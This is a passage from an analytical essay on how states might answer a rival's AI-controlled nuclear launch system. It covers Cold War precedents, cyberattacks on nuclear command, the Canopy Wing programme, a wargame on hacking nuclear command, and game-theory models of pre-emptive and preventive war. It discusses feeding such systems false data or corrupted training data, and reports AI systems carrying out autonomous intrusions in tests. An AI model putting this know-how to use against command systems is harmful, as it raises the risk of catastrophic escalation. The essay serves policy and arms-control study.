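In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM, and within weeks it launched the first two artificial satellites. A CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to the estimate that followed, which judged that the Soviet test programme had extremely high priority, "if indeed it is not presently on a 'crash' basis". Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy their bombers on the ground.

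The intelligence agencies pooled their views in secret estimates but disagreed. One *National Intelligence Estimate* (State Department text) forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, and the head of Air Force intelligence expected a figure near the top of that range. In another *National Intelligence Estimate* (State Department text), Army and Navy intelligence favoured projection "C" over the two used by other agencies. By September 1961, according to a memorandum published by the State Department, views of the Soviet force ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. That month a new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

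Even that was probably too high. According to a 1963 estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union had deployed only four launchers for its first-generation ICBM, all at one site. The low end of the earlier forecast was 35 times that number.

The United States meanwhile built the missiles, and by 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. It did so even though the missile gap that had frightened the public was in America's favour. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, although, according to Military Wiki, the director of the CIA had briefed him on the differing estimates that July. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, but the administration still sped up Polaris and the Minuteman ICBM that year. Its planners could reasonably argue that the Soviet force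 would grow, and by October 1963 it had grown to between 105 and 120 operational launchers.

Better intelligence, including satellite photographs, settled the question. The early Soviet launchers were large, so their absence from the photographs was evidence that they had not been built. Nobody can photograph launch software, so a "machine gap" might last much longer than the missile gap's four years.

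### The alarm over Soviet cybernetics

Around 1960 Soviet scientists promoted cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations, as a way to run a planned economy by computer. Gerovitch (2008), a history of why the Soviet Union never built a national computer network, describes the American reaction. An American reviewer of a Soviet book on cybernetics wondered whether it was one of the weapons with which Khrushchev meant to "bury" the West. The CIA set up a special branch to study the danger, and the branch reported on Soviet plans for a "Unified Information Net". In October 1962 one of Kennedy's top aides, relying on these reports, warned in a memo that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would bring "a tremendous advantage".

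The Soviet Union had real plans for the network but never built it. Soviet ministries and Party agencies argued over it for years, partly because whoever ran it would have gained power over everyone whose figures went into it. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) notes that Russians were still using abacuses well into the internet age. The CIA seems to have reported Soviet enthusiasts' aims accurately, but the White House mistook those aims for actual Soviet capabilities.

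The United States did not build a matching system for running its economy. The essay in Baltic Worlds instead connects the alarm with the origins of the internet. The dates fit, since the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in the same month as the White House memo, and his office later paid for the network from which the internet grew. But ARPA had already taken up research on computers for military command in 1961, partly because the Air Force had a large computer to spare. The alarm may have made money easier to find, but it is unlikely to have caused the programme.

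Of the three cases, this one most resembles a rival's launch machine, because the feared system was invisible, consisted largely of software, and was expected to improve control rather than add weapons. The response was a study group and research money, with no crash programme.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logical inference and understand ordinary language. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans in a 1983 book that Japan might take over leadership of the computer industry. That October ARPA, by then called DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it planned to spend about $600 million over five years.

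Japan was an American ally, and the fear was mainly about markets, but DARPA responded with military projects. It promised a driverless land vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In its plan, DARPA also expected defence against nuclear missiles to depend almost completely on automated systems, because people would be too slow.

DARPA spent roughly $1 billion over the following decade. The vehicle could eventually follow roads, but only slowly, and the agency dropped it before the end of the 1980s. By then DARPA was moving money from the original AI goals to faster computers. The research produced useful parallel machines and planning software, but nothing like the general machine intelligence described in the first plan. The Japanese project produced working machines that few people wanted to buy, because ordinary computers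 had become cheap and fast. The fear was wrong, but that would have been hard to tell from the 1983 announcements alone.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted a large programme that would combine research on chips, computer design and AI. DARPA could now point to Japan when asking Congress to support it.

### Programmes that need no rival

In all these cases some American officials wanted the money for reasons of their own. This supports an old complaint against Richardson. Smith quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction scheme "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought that each country's armaments policy followed its own imperatives. Others have pointed to interest groups, the demands of leading an alliance, or new technology that somebody wants to use.

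Budget figures cannot easily show whether a rival is driving a programme. The growth that Richardson found before 1914 could have come from an arms industry inside each country, regardless of the other side, or from both sides reacting to a third. Timing is better evidence. A programme driven by a rival should start after news of the rival's effort and slow down if that news turns out to be false. Strategic Computing partly fails the first half of this test, and the American missile build-up fails the second. Uncertainty about German progress helped to start the Manhattan Project and justify its risks, but that work also carried on after Germany had plainly lost the war.

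The Soviet command rocket, part of the Perimeter system, is one example of something like copying in nuclear command. But Soviet engineers began work on it thirteen years after the Americans had developed theirs, which is too long a delay for a crash programme, and Soviet accounts of Perimeter stress fear of decapitation rather than a wish to match the American rocket.

Rivals can matter even if the complaint is right. Kahn would have found the same programme harder to sell without Japan as a rival, and Kennedy needed the Soviet missiles as a campaign issue. A rival's system probably affects which proposals win when officials are already competing for money. If so, the United States would be most likely to copy a foreign launch machine when somebody in Washington already had a design ready.

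Bureaucracies can also block such a system, as the Soviet military did, by most accounts, with an automatic launch trigger. A state alarmed by a rival's machine would therefore probably do more research on automated command long before it gave a machine of its own the authority to launch.

### Is there an AI arms race?

Politicians and company leaders often speak of an AI race between the United States and China. The American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. In 2024 a commission advising Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as the best humans.

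According to Hatz, scholars mostly avoid calling the competition over AI as a whole an "arms race", because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Many prefer "technology race". They accept that an arms race in military AI could be part of it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that the nuclear arms race is similar enough to learn from, but lists differences. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons, and AI changes too quickly for negotiations to keep up.

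In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a race to AGI was under way when they wrote. On their definition, a state races only if its main aim in developing AI is to get there before others. A race also needs a finish, which is why people don't talk of a "GDP race". They worry that talk of a race does harm, because a country that announces one makes others more likely to join. A government may be right to race if its opponent is certain to do so, but its own conduct affects what the opponent does.

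The term "arms race" could fit the narrower case of automated launch. Smith defines an arms race as a lasting rivalry between hostile powers that leads them to compete in acquiring military capability. Chatbots and office software do not meet this definition, but an automated launch system would if one state built one because another had. So far the public evidence shows only work on command software in general. Fujimoto and Benz report, for example, that the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces through shared data gives AI a central part and lists integration with NC3 among its five lines of effort. A Russian or Chinese planner could read that as the start of an automated launch system, or as a long-overdue repair of old equipment.

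## Counter-systems: defeating the machine or getting round it

A state that discovers a rival's automated launch system could copy it or build a counter-system, meaning a weapon, tool or posture that defeats, evades or outlasts the rival's system. There is no public evidence of a counter-system aimed at launch software. But nuclear states have spent sixty years getting round one another's missile defences, and the United States seems to have planned to disable Soviet nuclear command.

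The rival could build weapons that evade the system's sensors or overwhelm the forces it controls. It could attack the system's links and sensors, or deceive it with false data. Or it could leave the system alone and change its own forces, for example by adding warheads, dispersing them or adopting launch on warning. Sabotaging the project before it enters service is closer to a preventive attack. The effects of these measures depend partly on whether the machine reacts to early warning or waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did.

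| Reply | Effect on an automated launch system | Effect on the risk of accidental launch |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that evade or overwhelm | A machine that reacts to early warning may see nothing; one that waits for explosions still works if enough of its equipment survives | Higher, if the owner makes the sensors more sensitive |
| Attacks on links and sensors | May silence the machine, or may meet one of its conditions for firing | Higher |
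| Deception of data or software | May hide a real attack or create a false one | Higher, and hard to estimate |
| Changes in the rival's own posture | None directly | Lower with submarines and other hidden forces, higher with launch on warning |

### How rivals got round missile defences

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to put missile interceptors around Moscow, and the United States planned defences of its own. The cheapest way to beat interceptors was to send more warheads than they could stop. In 1970 the United States started to deploy Minuteman III, an ICBM with three warheads that could each hit a different target. A submarine missile with about ten warheads followed in 1971, and the Soviet Union had its own multiple warheads by the middle of the decade. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, although the number of missiles hardly changed. Missile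 defence was only part of the reason for this increase, because planners also wanted to cover more targets.

Britain had four missile submarines and could not simply add hundreds of warheads. It spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret programme that fitted its missiles with decoys to confuse Moscow's interceptors.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed each superpower two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States opened a site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it within months. A separate 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides kept adding warheads even after the treaty had limited the defences that helped to justify them.

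In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences, many of them in space, meant to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Some Soviet design bureaus won money for their own space weapons, and in May 1987 a large prototype failed to reach orbit. Soviet scientists mostly recommended an "asymmetric" reply of decoys and extra warheads, which would cost far less than a shield. SDI never produced a working shield. In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel because he thought nobody could rely on a huge program that they could not test under realistic conditions. His objection applies at least as strongly to software that controls nuclear launches.

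The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. It said that it needed protection against small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and it has since installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. That is one interceptor for about every 40 strategic warheads that Russia has deployed. In March 2018 Putin nevertheless presented several new weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal:

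- Avangard, a glider that an ICBM releases and that manoeuvres at very high speed on the way to its target;
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range;
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and avoid missile defences altogether.

Russia announced that Avangard had entered service in December 2019. In October 2025 it said that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in a test and that Poseidon had travelled under nuclear power. Soviet engineers began work on the Avangard glider in the late 1980s as a reply to SDI, and it entered service about a quarter of a century after SDI had ended.

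American plans have since grown. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, to protect the country against Russia and China as well as smaller powers, partly with interceptors in space. In May he put its cost at $175 billion and promised to finish it in about three years. Russia and China called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement that month. Russia's new weapons and China's larger arsenal both began years earlier, so it is harder to say what either country has built in response. However, the legal obstacles to adding warheads have gone. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) points out that New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in 2026, and warns that both could grow for the first time in decades.

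Rivals in this history responded to what a system might one day do, long before it worked, and they usually looked for a cheaper way round it. They also kept the weapons they had built in response. Rivals would probably react to automated launch in the same ways. If a state announced such a system and later dropped it, its rivals might keep their counter-systems for decades.

### Why a launch machine is different

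A missile shield threatens a rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival needs new weapons to be as safe as before. An automated launch system poses no such threat. If the United States built a dead hand, Russian missiles could reach American cities as easily as they can now, but American retaliation would be more certain. A government that never intended to strike first would therefore have little reason to buy weapons that get round the system. Buying them would suggest that it wanted to keep the option of a first strike, which would give the owner a reason to leave the system switched on.

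An attacker also can't exhaust a launch machine by sending more warheads, as it could a missile defence. A hundred interceptors can stop at most a hundred warheads, so three hundred warheads would overwhelm them. A launch machine has no such limit, and it can recognise a large attack more easily than a small one. To defeat it, the attacker would have to destroy the missiles it controls, or destroy the machine before it could send the order.

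Finally, a launch machine that fired by mistake could start a nuclear war, while an interceptor launched by mistake would probably fall into the sea. Anything that made the machine's owner adjust it in a hurry would therefore matter much more than it would with an interceptor system.

A simple calculation shows how stealthy weapons could push the owner towards such an adjustment. Suppose that software scores each event its sensors detect on how closely it resembles an attack. Harmless events score 0 on average and real attacks score 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The owner will accept a 1 per cent chance of missing an attack, so it sets the alarm at 3.67. About one harmless event in 8,000 would score higher than that, so with 1,000 harmless events a year, the software would raise a false alarm about once every eight years.

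Suppose the rival then introduces stealthier missiles, which score only 5. To keep the chance of missing an attack at 1 per cent, the owner has to lower the alarm threshold to 2.67. About one harmless event in 260 scores higher than that, which means nearly four false alarms a year. The rival has made false alarms about thirty times as common without touching the machine. These figures are invented, and a good system would check one kind of sensor against another. The owner could avoid the extra false alarms by accepting more missed attacks and relying on submarines to retaliate, or by making the machine wait for explosions.

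### Attacks on links, and Canopy Wing

A rival could attack the communications and sensors that a launch machine needs instead of building new missiles. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) discusses how hackers might stop a computer like the one in *Dr. Strangelove* from detecting an attack or ordering retaliation. They might also set it off, either deliberately or through a mistake during the intrusion.

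The danger of a mistake would depend on what the machine does when it loses contact with its owner. Cutting a link would disable a machine that shuts down when contact is lost, but it would bring a machine closer to firing if that machine treats lost contact as a sign that the leaders are dead. Perimeter worked in the second way, although by the best account a cut link alone would not have set it off. An attacker would need to know details like these before interfering with the system, and the owner would try hard to keep them secret.

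The best-known plan to disable a rival's nuclear command is Canopy Wing, a secret American programme from the Cold War. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) reports that an East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a NATO source. The documents described strikes on command centres and measures to disrupt Soviet communications just before an attack so that Soviet forces could not retaliate. Warsaw Pact officials who learned of the programme recalled that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that it appears to have been meant to help NATO strike first and limit the damage from any Soviet weapons that survived.

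Gartzke and Lindsay admit that the details remain sketchy. The evidence reached the public through a hostile intelligence service, and the documents do not prove that the United States could have done what they described. But Canopy Wing fits other American programmes of the time for attacking Soviet nuclear forces, and it shows that Soviet fears of losing command links had some basis. The Soviet officers who explained Perimeter talked about American missiles and published nuclear strategy rather than Canopy Wing, which weakens the case that Perimeter was a reply to it.

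A blackout alone would have been of little use. As Gartzke and Lindsay explain, the Soviet Union would eventually have restored its communications, and by then it would have expected an attack and known more about how the United States had got in. The United States would have had only one chance, so it would have been under pressure to follow the blackout with a massive strike. A cyberattack on a modern launch machine would create the same pressure, because the machine's owner could repair the flaw once it discovered the attack.

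Secrecy adds another danger. Nuclear deterrence works best when states show what they can do, but an attacker has to hide any flaw it has found in an enemy's command system. The attacker may therefore know that the enemy's threats are empty while the enemy still believes in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute a province worth 100 and that fighting would cost each of them 20. If each thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each would accept any share above 30, so many divisions would satisfy both. If one has secretly disabled the other's missiles and now expects a 95 per cent chance of winning, it will hold out for at least 75. The other still wants at least 30, so their demands total 105 and no division satisfies both. The attacker can't explain its demand without giving away the secret. A leader who trusted an automated launch system completely might be especially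 slow to give way.

If the target discovers the attack, it might launch while it still can, or it might realise how weak it is and compromise. Gartzke and Lindsay consider both plausible. Officials would have some chance of working out what had happened, though this may be difficult. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a state could mistake spying for an attack, how malicious software could spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones, and how a state could blame one enemy for another country's operation. An automated system that counted interference as evidence of an attack would have no way to distinguish between these cases.

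Lindsay stresses how hard it is to get into nuclear command systems remotely and control them without being noticed, and hackers have to design almost every operation for its specific target. Newer nuclear states such as North Korea may have weaker protection than the United States. AI may also make these operations easier. In 2026 tests, AI systems carried out long, multi-step intrusions with little human help. But those tests used ordinary software and simulated networks, not NC3, where an attacker would first have to find out how secret and often very old equipment works.

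### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

The best evidence of how people might use such a weapon comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at eleven locations, including the Naval War College and sites in Thailand, Norway and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American, more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and roughly one in six had expertise in nuclear weapons.

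Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the region as its own. In the second, the neighbour had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, but nobody played the neighbour, so they never saw how it would react.

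Schneider and colleagues randomly gave the teams different cyber capabilities. Some teams had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some were told they had a "vulnerability", meaning that the neighbour probably had the same weapon against them. Others had both or neither. The exploit and vulnerability briefings used almost identical wording about how well the weapon would work.

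| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None to use | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None to use | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did so. This contradicts the common view that a state will strike first because it fears losing control of its weapons. Teams with a vulnerability but no exploit tended to become more cautious, and several players explained that they doubted their own nuclear weapons would work.

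Having an exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 intended to use a cyber exploit, including 19 that combined it with other kinds of attack. The teams seem to have trusted the exploit more than the briefing justified. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. Some players also thought a cyberattack on nuclear command was a relatively mild step because the neighbour might not find out who was responsible.

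The game is limited evidence of how real governments would act. Only 9 per cent of the teams in the second scenario, ten at most, used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful to study the worst case. Real leaders would have more to lose, and their advisers would know more about whether the weapon was likely to work.

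Some of the vulnerable teams turned to automated or pre-delegated launch. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", hoping to persuade the neighbour that a first strike would be suicidal. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A third, which had both an exploit and a vulnerability, told lower-ranking commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on their NC3, and planned to inform the neighbour. Under this plan, a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams chose automation or pre-delegation, but they quote only some of the plans and do not give a count.

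A tool built to defeat a dead hand could therefore lead the other side to build one, or to loosen the conditions under which an existing one fires. The side with the exploit would be more likely than before to be hit by an accidental launch. Schneider and colleagues recommend that states spread their command networks over more links and centres, so that no attacker can be confident of disabling them. This would also weaken the argument for automation, because leaders would be more likely to keep control of their weapons.

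### Deceiving the data or the software

A rival could also leave the machine running and feed it false information. An attacker would gain most by making a real attack look harmless. Causing a false alarm would be suicidal for the rival, since the missiles launched in response would land on its own territory. But a third country or a terrorist group that wanted two enemies to destroy each other might have reason to cause one.

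How an attacker could deceive the system depends on its software. A system like Perimeter checks a short list of physical signs, and an attacker would have to imitate or conceal each one. A system that has learned from examples may depend on patterns its designers cannot describe. Su and colleagues report that both nuclear and non-nuclear states worry about AI vulnerabilities in NC3, and warn that corrupted training data could skew an AI's advice without anyone noticing, because its reasoning is hard to inspect. They cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on internet governance, who has written that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system in an emergency.

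Attacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making carry the greatest risk of escalation, according to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability Networked Instability*. A state that finds false data in one part of its system has to doubt the rest, including reports that nothing is happening, whereas a state whose radar is destroyed knows what it has lost. People can respond to this doubt by waiting for more evidence, but an automated launch system will keep acting on its data until someone turns it off.

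Deception could also lead an owner to adjust the machine badly. Su and colleagues describe a fear that a warning system might miss a precise or stealthy strike (a false negative), and say this fear may push states to use AI more widely and more quickly. A government that had caught a rival hiding objects from its sensors might set the software to report an attack on weaker evidence, which would increase false alarms, as in the earlier calculation.

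Military researchers in the United States and China publish work on this problem. DARPA has funded programmes to protect AI systems from deliberate deception and to test them as an enemy would. Chinese military writers have discussed misleading an opponent's algorithms with false data, and have also worried that China's own systems could be fooled. This work mostly concerns drones, target recognition and battlefield command. It shows that both countries see an enemy's AI as a target, but not that either has planned to deceive the other's nuclear command. American officials may have increased rivals' interest in the subject. In March 2026 the head of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing large flows of data, according to the Arms Control Association.

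The people around the machine may be easier to deceive than the machine itself. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media during the fighting with India in May 2025. They cite no source for this and do not claim that either government believed the recording. But a leader who saw such a report might switch on an automated launch system as a precaution, and the forgery would then raise the risk of an accident even if it deceived none of the system's sensors.

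### More warheads, dispersal and launch on warning

A state can also respond without trying to defeat the machine. Su and colleagues expect that a government that fears for its second-strike capability may build a wider variety of nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. Both would help it retaliate, but they would have almost opposite effects on the risk of accidental launch.

China is the clearest current example of a state that seems to be doing both. For decades it had a small arsenal, kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found three large new missile fields with a total of about 320 silos. In its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon put China's arsenal in the low 600s and expected it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon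 also judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos.

Silos are easy targets, so they make most sense for a state that plans to launch on warning or wants to force an attacker to use up warheads on them. The Pentagon thinks China is working towards a launch-on-warning posture called "early warning counterstrike". It also reports that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. That would leave Chinese leaders a little over twenty minutes before a missile with a half-hour flight arrived. China still says it will never use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning would be compatible with that promise if the warning was correct.

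The Pentagon has an interest in making China look threatening, and outsiders cannot tell from a silo what orders its crew has. The early-warning satellites and practice launches support the Pentagon's view better than the silos alone do. The United States has no dead hand for China to react to, but Chinese strategists have long worried about American missile defences and about precise weapons that could destroy much of their force. China is therefore a parallel case, showing how a state behaves when it doubts its second strike. An automated American system might prompt the same behaviour if Chinese leaders thought the machine would support a surprise attack.

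Launch on warning would be a poor response to the risk that a rival's machine might fire by mistake. If the machine misread its sensors and launched a single missile, a state that waited would lose a base or, at worst, a city, and would then have time to learn that no other missiles were coming. Under launch on warning, the same state might fire dozens of missiles in reply to an accident. Its own sensors would also be another source of false alarms.

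If a state puts extra warheads on submarines or mobile launchers, more of them will survive an attack, so it can wait before deciding whether to launch. But extra warheads on accurate missiles aimed at a rival's silos and bunkers give the rival a stronger reason to automate its launch orders and to switch the system on early in a crisis. Moving weapons away from their bases makes them harder to destroy but also harder to reach with an order, so leaders may feel pressure to delegate launch authority in advance.

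The safer responses usually take longer. A missile submarine takes many years to design and build, and new command networks can take almost as long. A government that already has warning satellites and missiles in silos needs only an afternoon to order its crews to launch on warning. If it learned of a rival's AI command system during a crisis, it would have to choose from what it could do that week, and most of those options would make an accident more likely.

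## Plans to strike first

A government might attack a rival that was putting an AI in command of its nuclear weapons. It might try to destroy the rival's missiles and command bunkers before the AI could send an order, or wreck the system before anyone switched it on. The attack would be pre-emptive if the government believed that the rival was about to attack, and preventive if it expected no attack soon but feared that the AI would make the rival stronger later. A government that attacks pre-emptively thinks it has hours or days to act, while one that attacks preventively has usually had months to plan and could wait longer.

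The usual example of a pre-emptive strike is Israel's air attack of June 1967, which destroyed Egypt's aircraft on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai. The usual example of a preventive strike is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, before Iraq could use it to make a bomb. Pre-emptive wars are rare. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), counted three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980.

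No public document shows a plan to attack a rival because it was automating its nuclear launch. Such a plan would be weak evidence of intent anyway, because military staffs write plans for wars that nobody means to fight. In 1930 the United States approved War Plan Red, for a war with Britain that included invading Canada. The first American nuclear war plan to cover all the services took effect in 1961 and could serve for pre-emption as well as retaliation. Better signs of intent would be a date for the attack, troop movements that fitted the plan, or diplomats asking other governments how they would react. A rival that stole a plan could not tell from the list of targets how reluctant the cabinet was to use it.

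### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may think the burglar thinks so, so either may fire to avoid being shot.

Suppose a state in this position values peace at 0, striking first at −60, because the enemy will still retaliate with something, and being struck at −100. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected value of −100*p*, so the state does better to strike once *p* is above 60 per cent.

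| The rival's launch system | Value of striking first | Strike once the chance of being attacked exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human command | −60 | 60% |
| Automated, switched on, and certain to retaliate | −95 | 95% |
| Automated system not yet switched on, old command links partly out of use | −40 | 40% |

The machine can therefore make a crisis more stable once it is working, but can also make the months before that more dangerous. If the rival did not know about the machine, or expected to destroy it, the threshold would stay at 60 per cent.

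Each side's fear of attack depends on the other's. Suppose A and B each see a 30 per cent chance that the other has already decided on war. If the other has not, it is peaceful and would strike only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 90 per cent. At 30 per cent, no peaceful government is frightened enough to strike, so both estimates stay at 30 per cent.

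Suppose an incident raises the first figure, the chance that the other government is not peaceful, by ten points to 40 per cent. One peaceful government in six would strike at that level of fear, so each side's estimate of the chance of attack rises to 50 per cent. At 50 per cent a third of peaceful governments would strike, which raises the estimate to 60, and it keeps rising in steps of ten until both sides think an attack is certain. The incident has then started a war between two governments that may both have wanted peace. If every peaceful government's threshold for striking had been 95 per cent, the same incident would have left the estimates at 40.

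The machine's own errors add to the rival's risk. If a rival sees a 10 per cent chance of a deliberate attack, and a 5 per cent chance that the machine would otherwise fire by mistake during the crisis, its total risk is 14.5 per cent, still far below 95 per cent. Attacking a machine that is already on would also bring about the launch the attacker feared. The fear of a mistaken launch is therefore a reason to attack, if at all, only before the system is running.

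A state could shorten the dangerous period by keeping its old command links in full use until the new system worked, and by installing it when relations were calm. Neither is likely if the state is building the system because of a crisis.

### Preventive war and promises that do not bind

A government that expects no attack this year may still fear what its rival will be able to do in five years. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found that several explanations of war that had seemed unrelated involve the same cause, a large and rapid shift in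 power.

The argument works even when both states know everything about each other. Suppose states A and B divide something worth 100 a year for two years. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but B is building a weapon that will cut A's chance to 30 per cent next year. Each side loses 10 in a war, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

- If A fights now, it expects 70 per cent of 200, less 10, which is 130.
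- If A waits, B can give it at most 100 this year. Next year B needs to offer only what A could get by fighting then, which is 30 per cent of 100, less 10, or 20. A's total is at most 120.

So A fights, and B expects only 50 from the war. Both would have preferred a deal that gave A 140 and B 60, but that deal requires B to hand over 40 next year. By then 20 would be enough to keep A from fighting, and A has no way to make B give more. If the shift were smaller, with the weapon cutting A's chance only to 50 per cent, A could count on 40 next year and would keep the peace.

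The damage A would suffer in a war also matters. In this example A never fights if that damage would exceed 40, because it could get 100 this year by waiting. The damage from nuclear retaliation would be many times the value of almost anything the two states might be arguing about.

The theory applies poorly to a dead hand that only retaliates, because a rival loses bargaining power only if it had some use for a decapitation strike. It applies better when the owner might use the machine for conquest, as Putin does in Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonian scenario, or when the owner's AI can also find hidden submarines.

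A rival might also want to prevent accidents. If a machine would fire in error once a century on average, the chance that it does so within twenty years is about 18 per cent. If being struck is valued at −100, the expected loss is 18. That is too small to justify a strike that would bring a loss of 60, or even 40, but it could justify sabotage that would bring a loss of 5, provided the sabotage did not set the machine off.

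### Attacking a programme that may not exist

Fearon and Powell treated the shift in power as something that simply happens. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), pointed out that most sudden shifts come from a decision to build something, and that the state building it can foresee an attack. On their account, preventive war happens only if the rival would lose less by attacking than by allowing the shift, and the programme has a fair chance of going unnoticed. If the first condition held but the rival could see every programme, the threat of attack would deter states from starting programmes, and there would be no war.

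A numerical example illustrates both conditions. Suppose a state is considering building a secret weapon. It would lose 5 by building the weapon, and if it finished, it would gain 25 and its rival would lose 50. The rival can stop the project by attacking, but would lose 20 by doing so. The first state would lose 40 in an attack, whether or not it was building anything.

If the rival has proof of the programme, it attacks, because it would lose 20 by attacking and 50 by tolerating the programme. If the loss from attacking were 60, it would tolerate even a proven programme. The builder's choice therefore depends on the chance of being caught. At 50 per cent, building brings an expected loss of 12.5, so the state does not build. At 10 per cent, building brings an expected gain of 13.5, so it does. Above about 31 per cent, building brings an expected loss, so the rival can rely on deterrence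 and has no need to attack without evidence.

Below 31 per cent the rival knows that the other state is tempted to build, so finding nothing does little to reassure it. It gains by attacking without proof if it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above 40 per cent. The chance tends to settle at that level, because if it were higher the rival would be sure to attack and building would not be worthwhile, and if it were lower the rival would hold off and building would be worthwhile again. So six out of ten attacks made without proof would hit a state that was building nothing. If the rival's loss from an attack were only 10, the threshold would drop to 20 per cent and eight out of ten such attacks would be mistaken. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that is building nothing. Their example is the American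 invasion of Iraq in 2003, which found no stockpiles of the weapons it was meant to remove.

Launch software meets the second condition about as well as anything could, because outsiders can hardly see it. The first condition protects the states most likely to build it. Each of them already has nuclear weapons, and a rival that attacked one able to retaliate would lose far more than it loses to a dead hand. A non-nuclear state could not own such a system. The least protected state is one with a few vulnerable missiles and a rival that believes it could destroy them all.

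### Operation RYAN and the KGB's computer

The Soviet Union set up an intelligence operation to warn it of a nuclear attack early enough for it to strike first. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered the KGB and military intelligence to look for signs of a surprise attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

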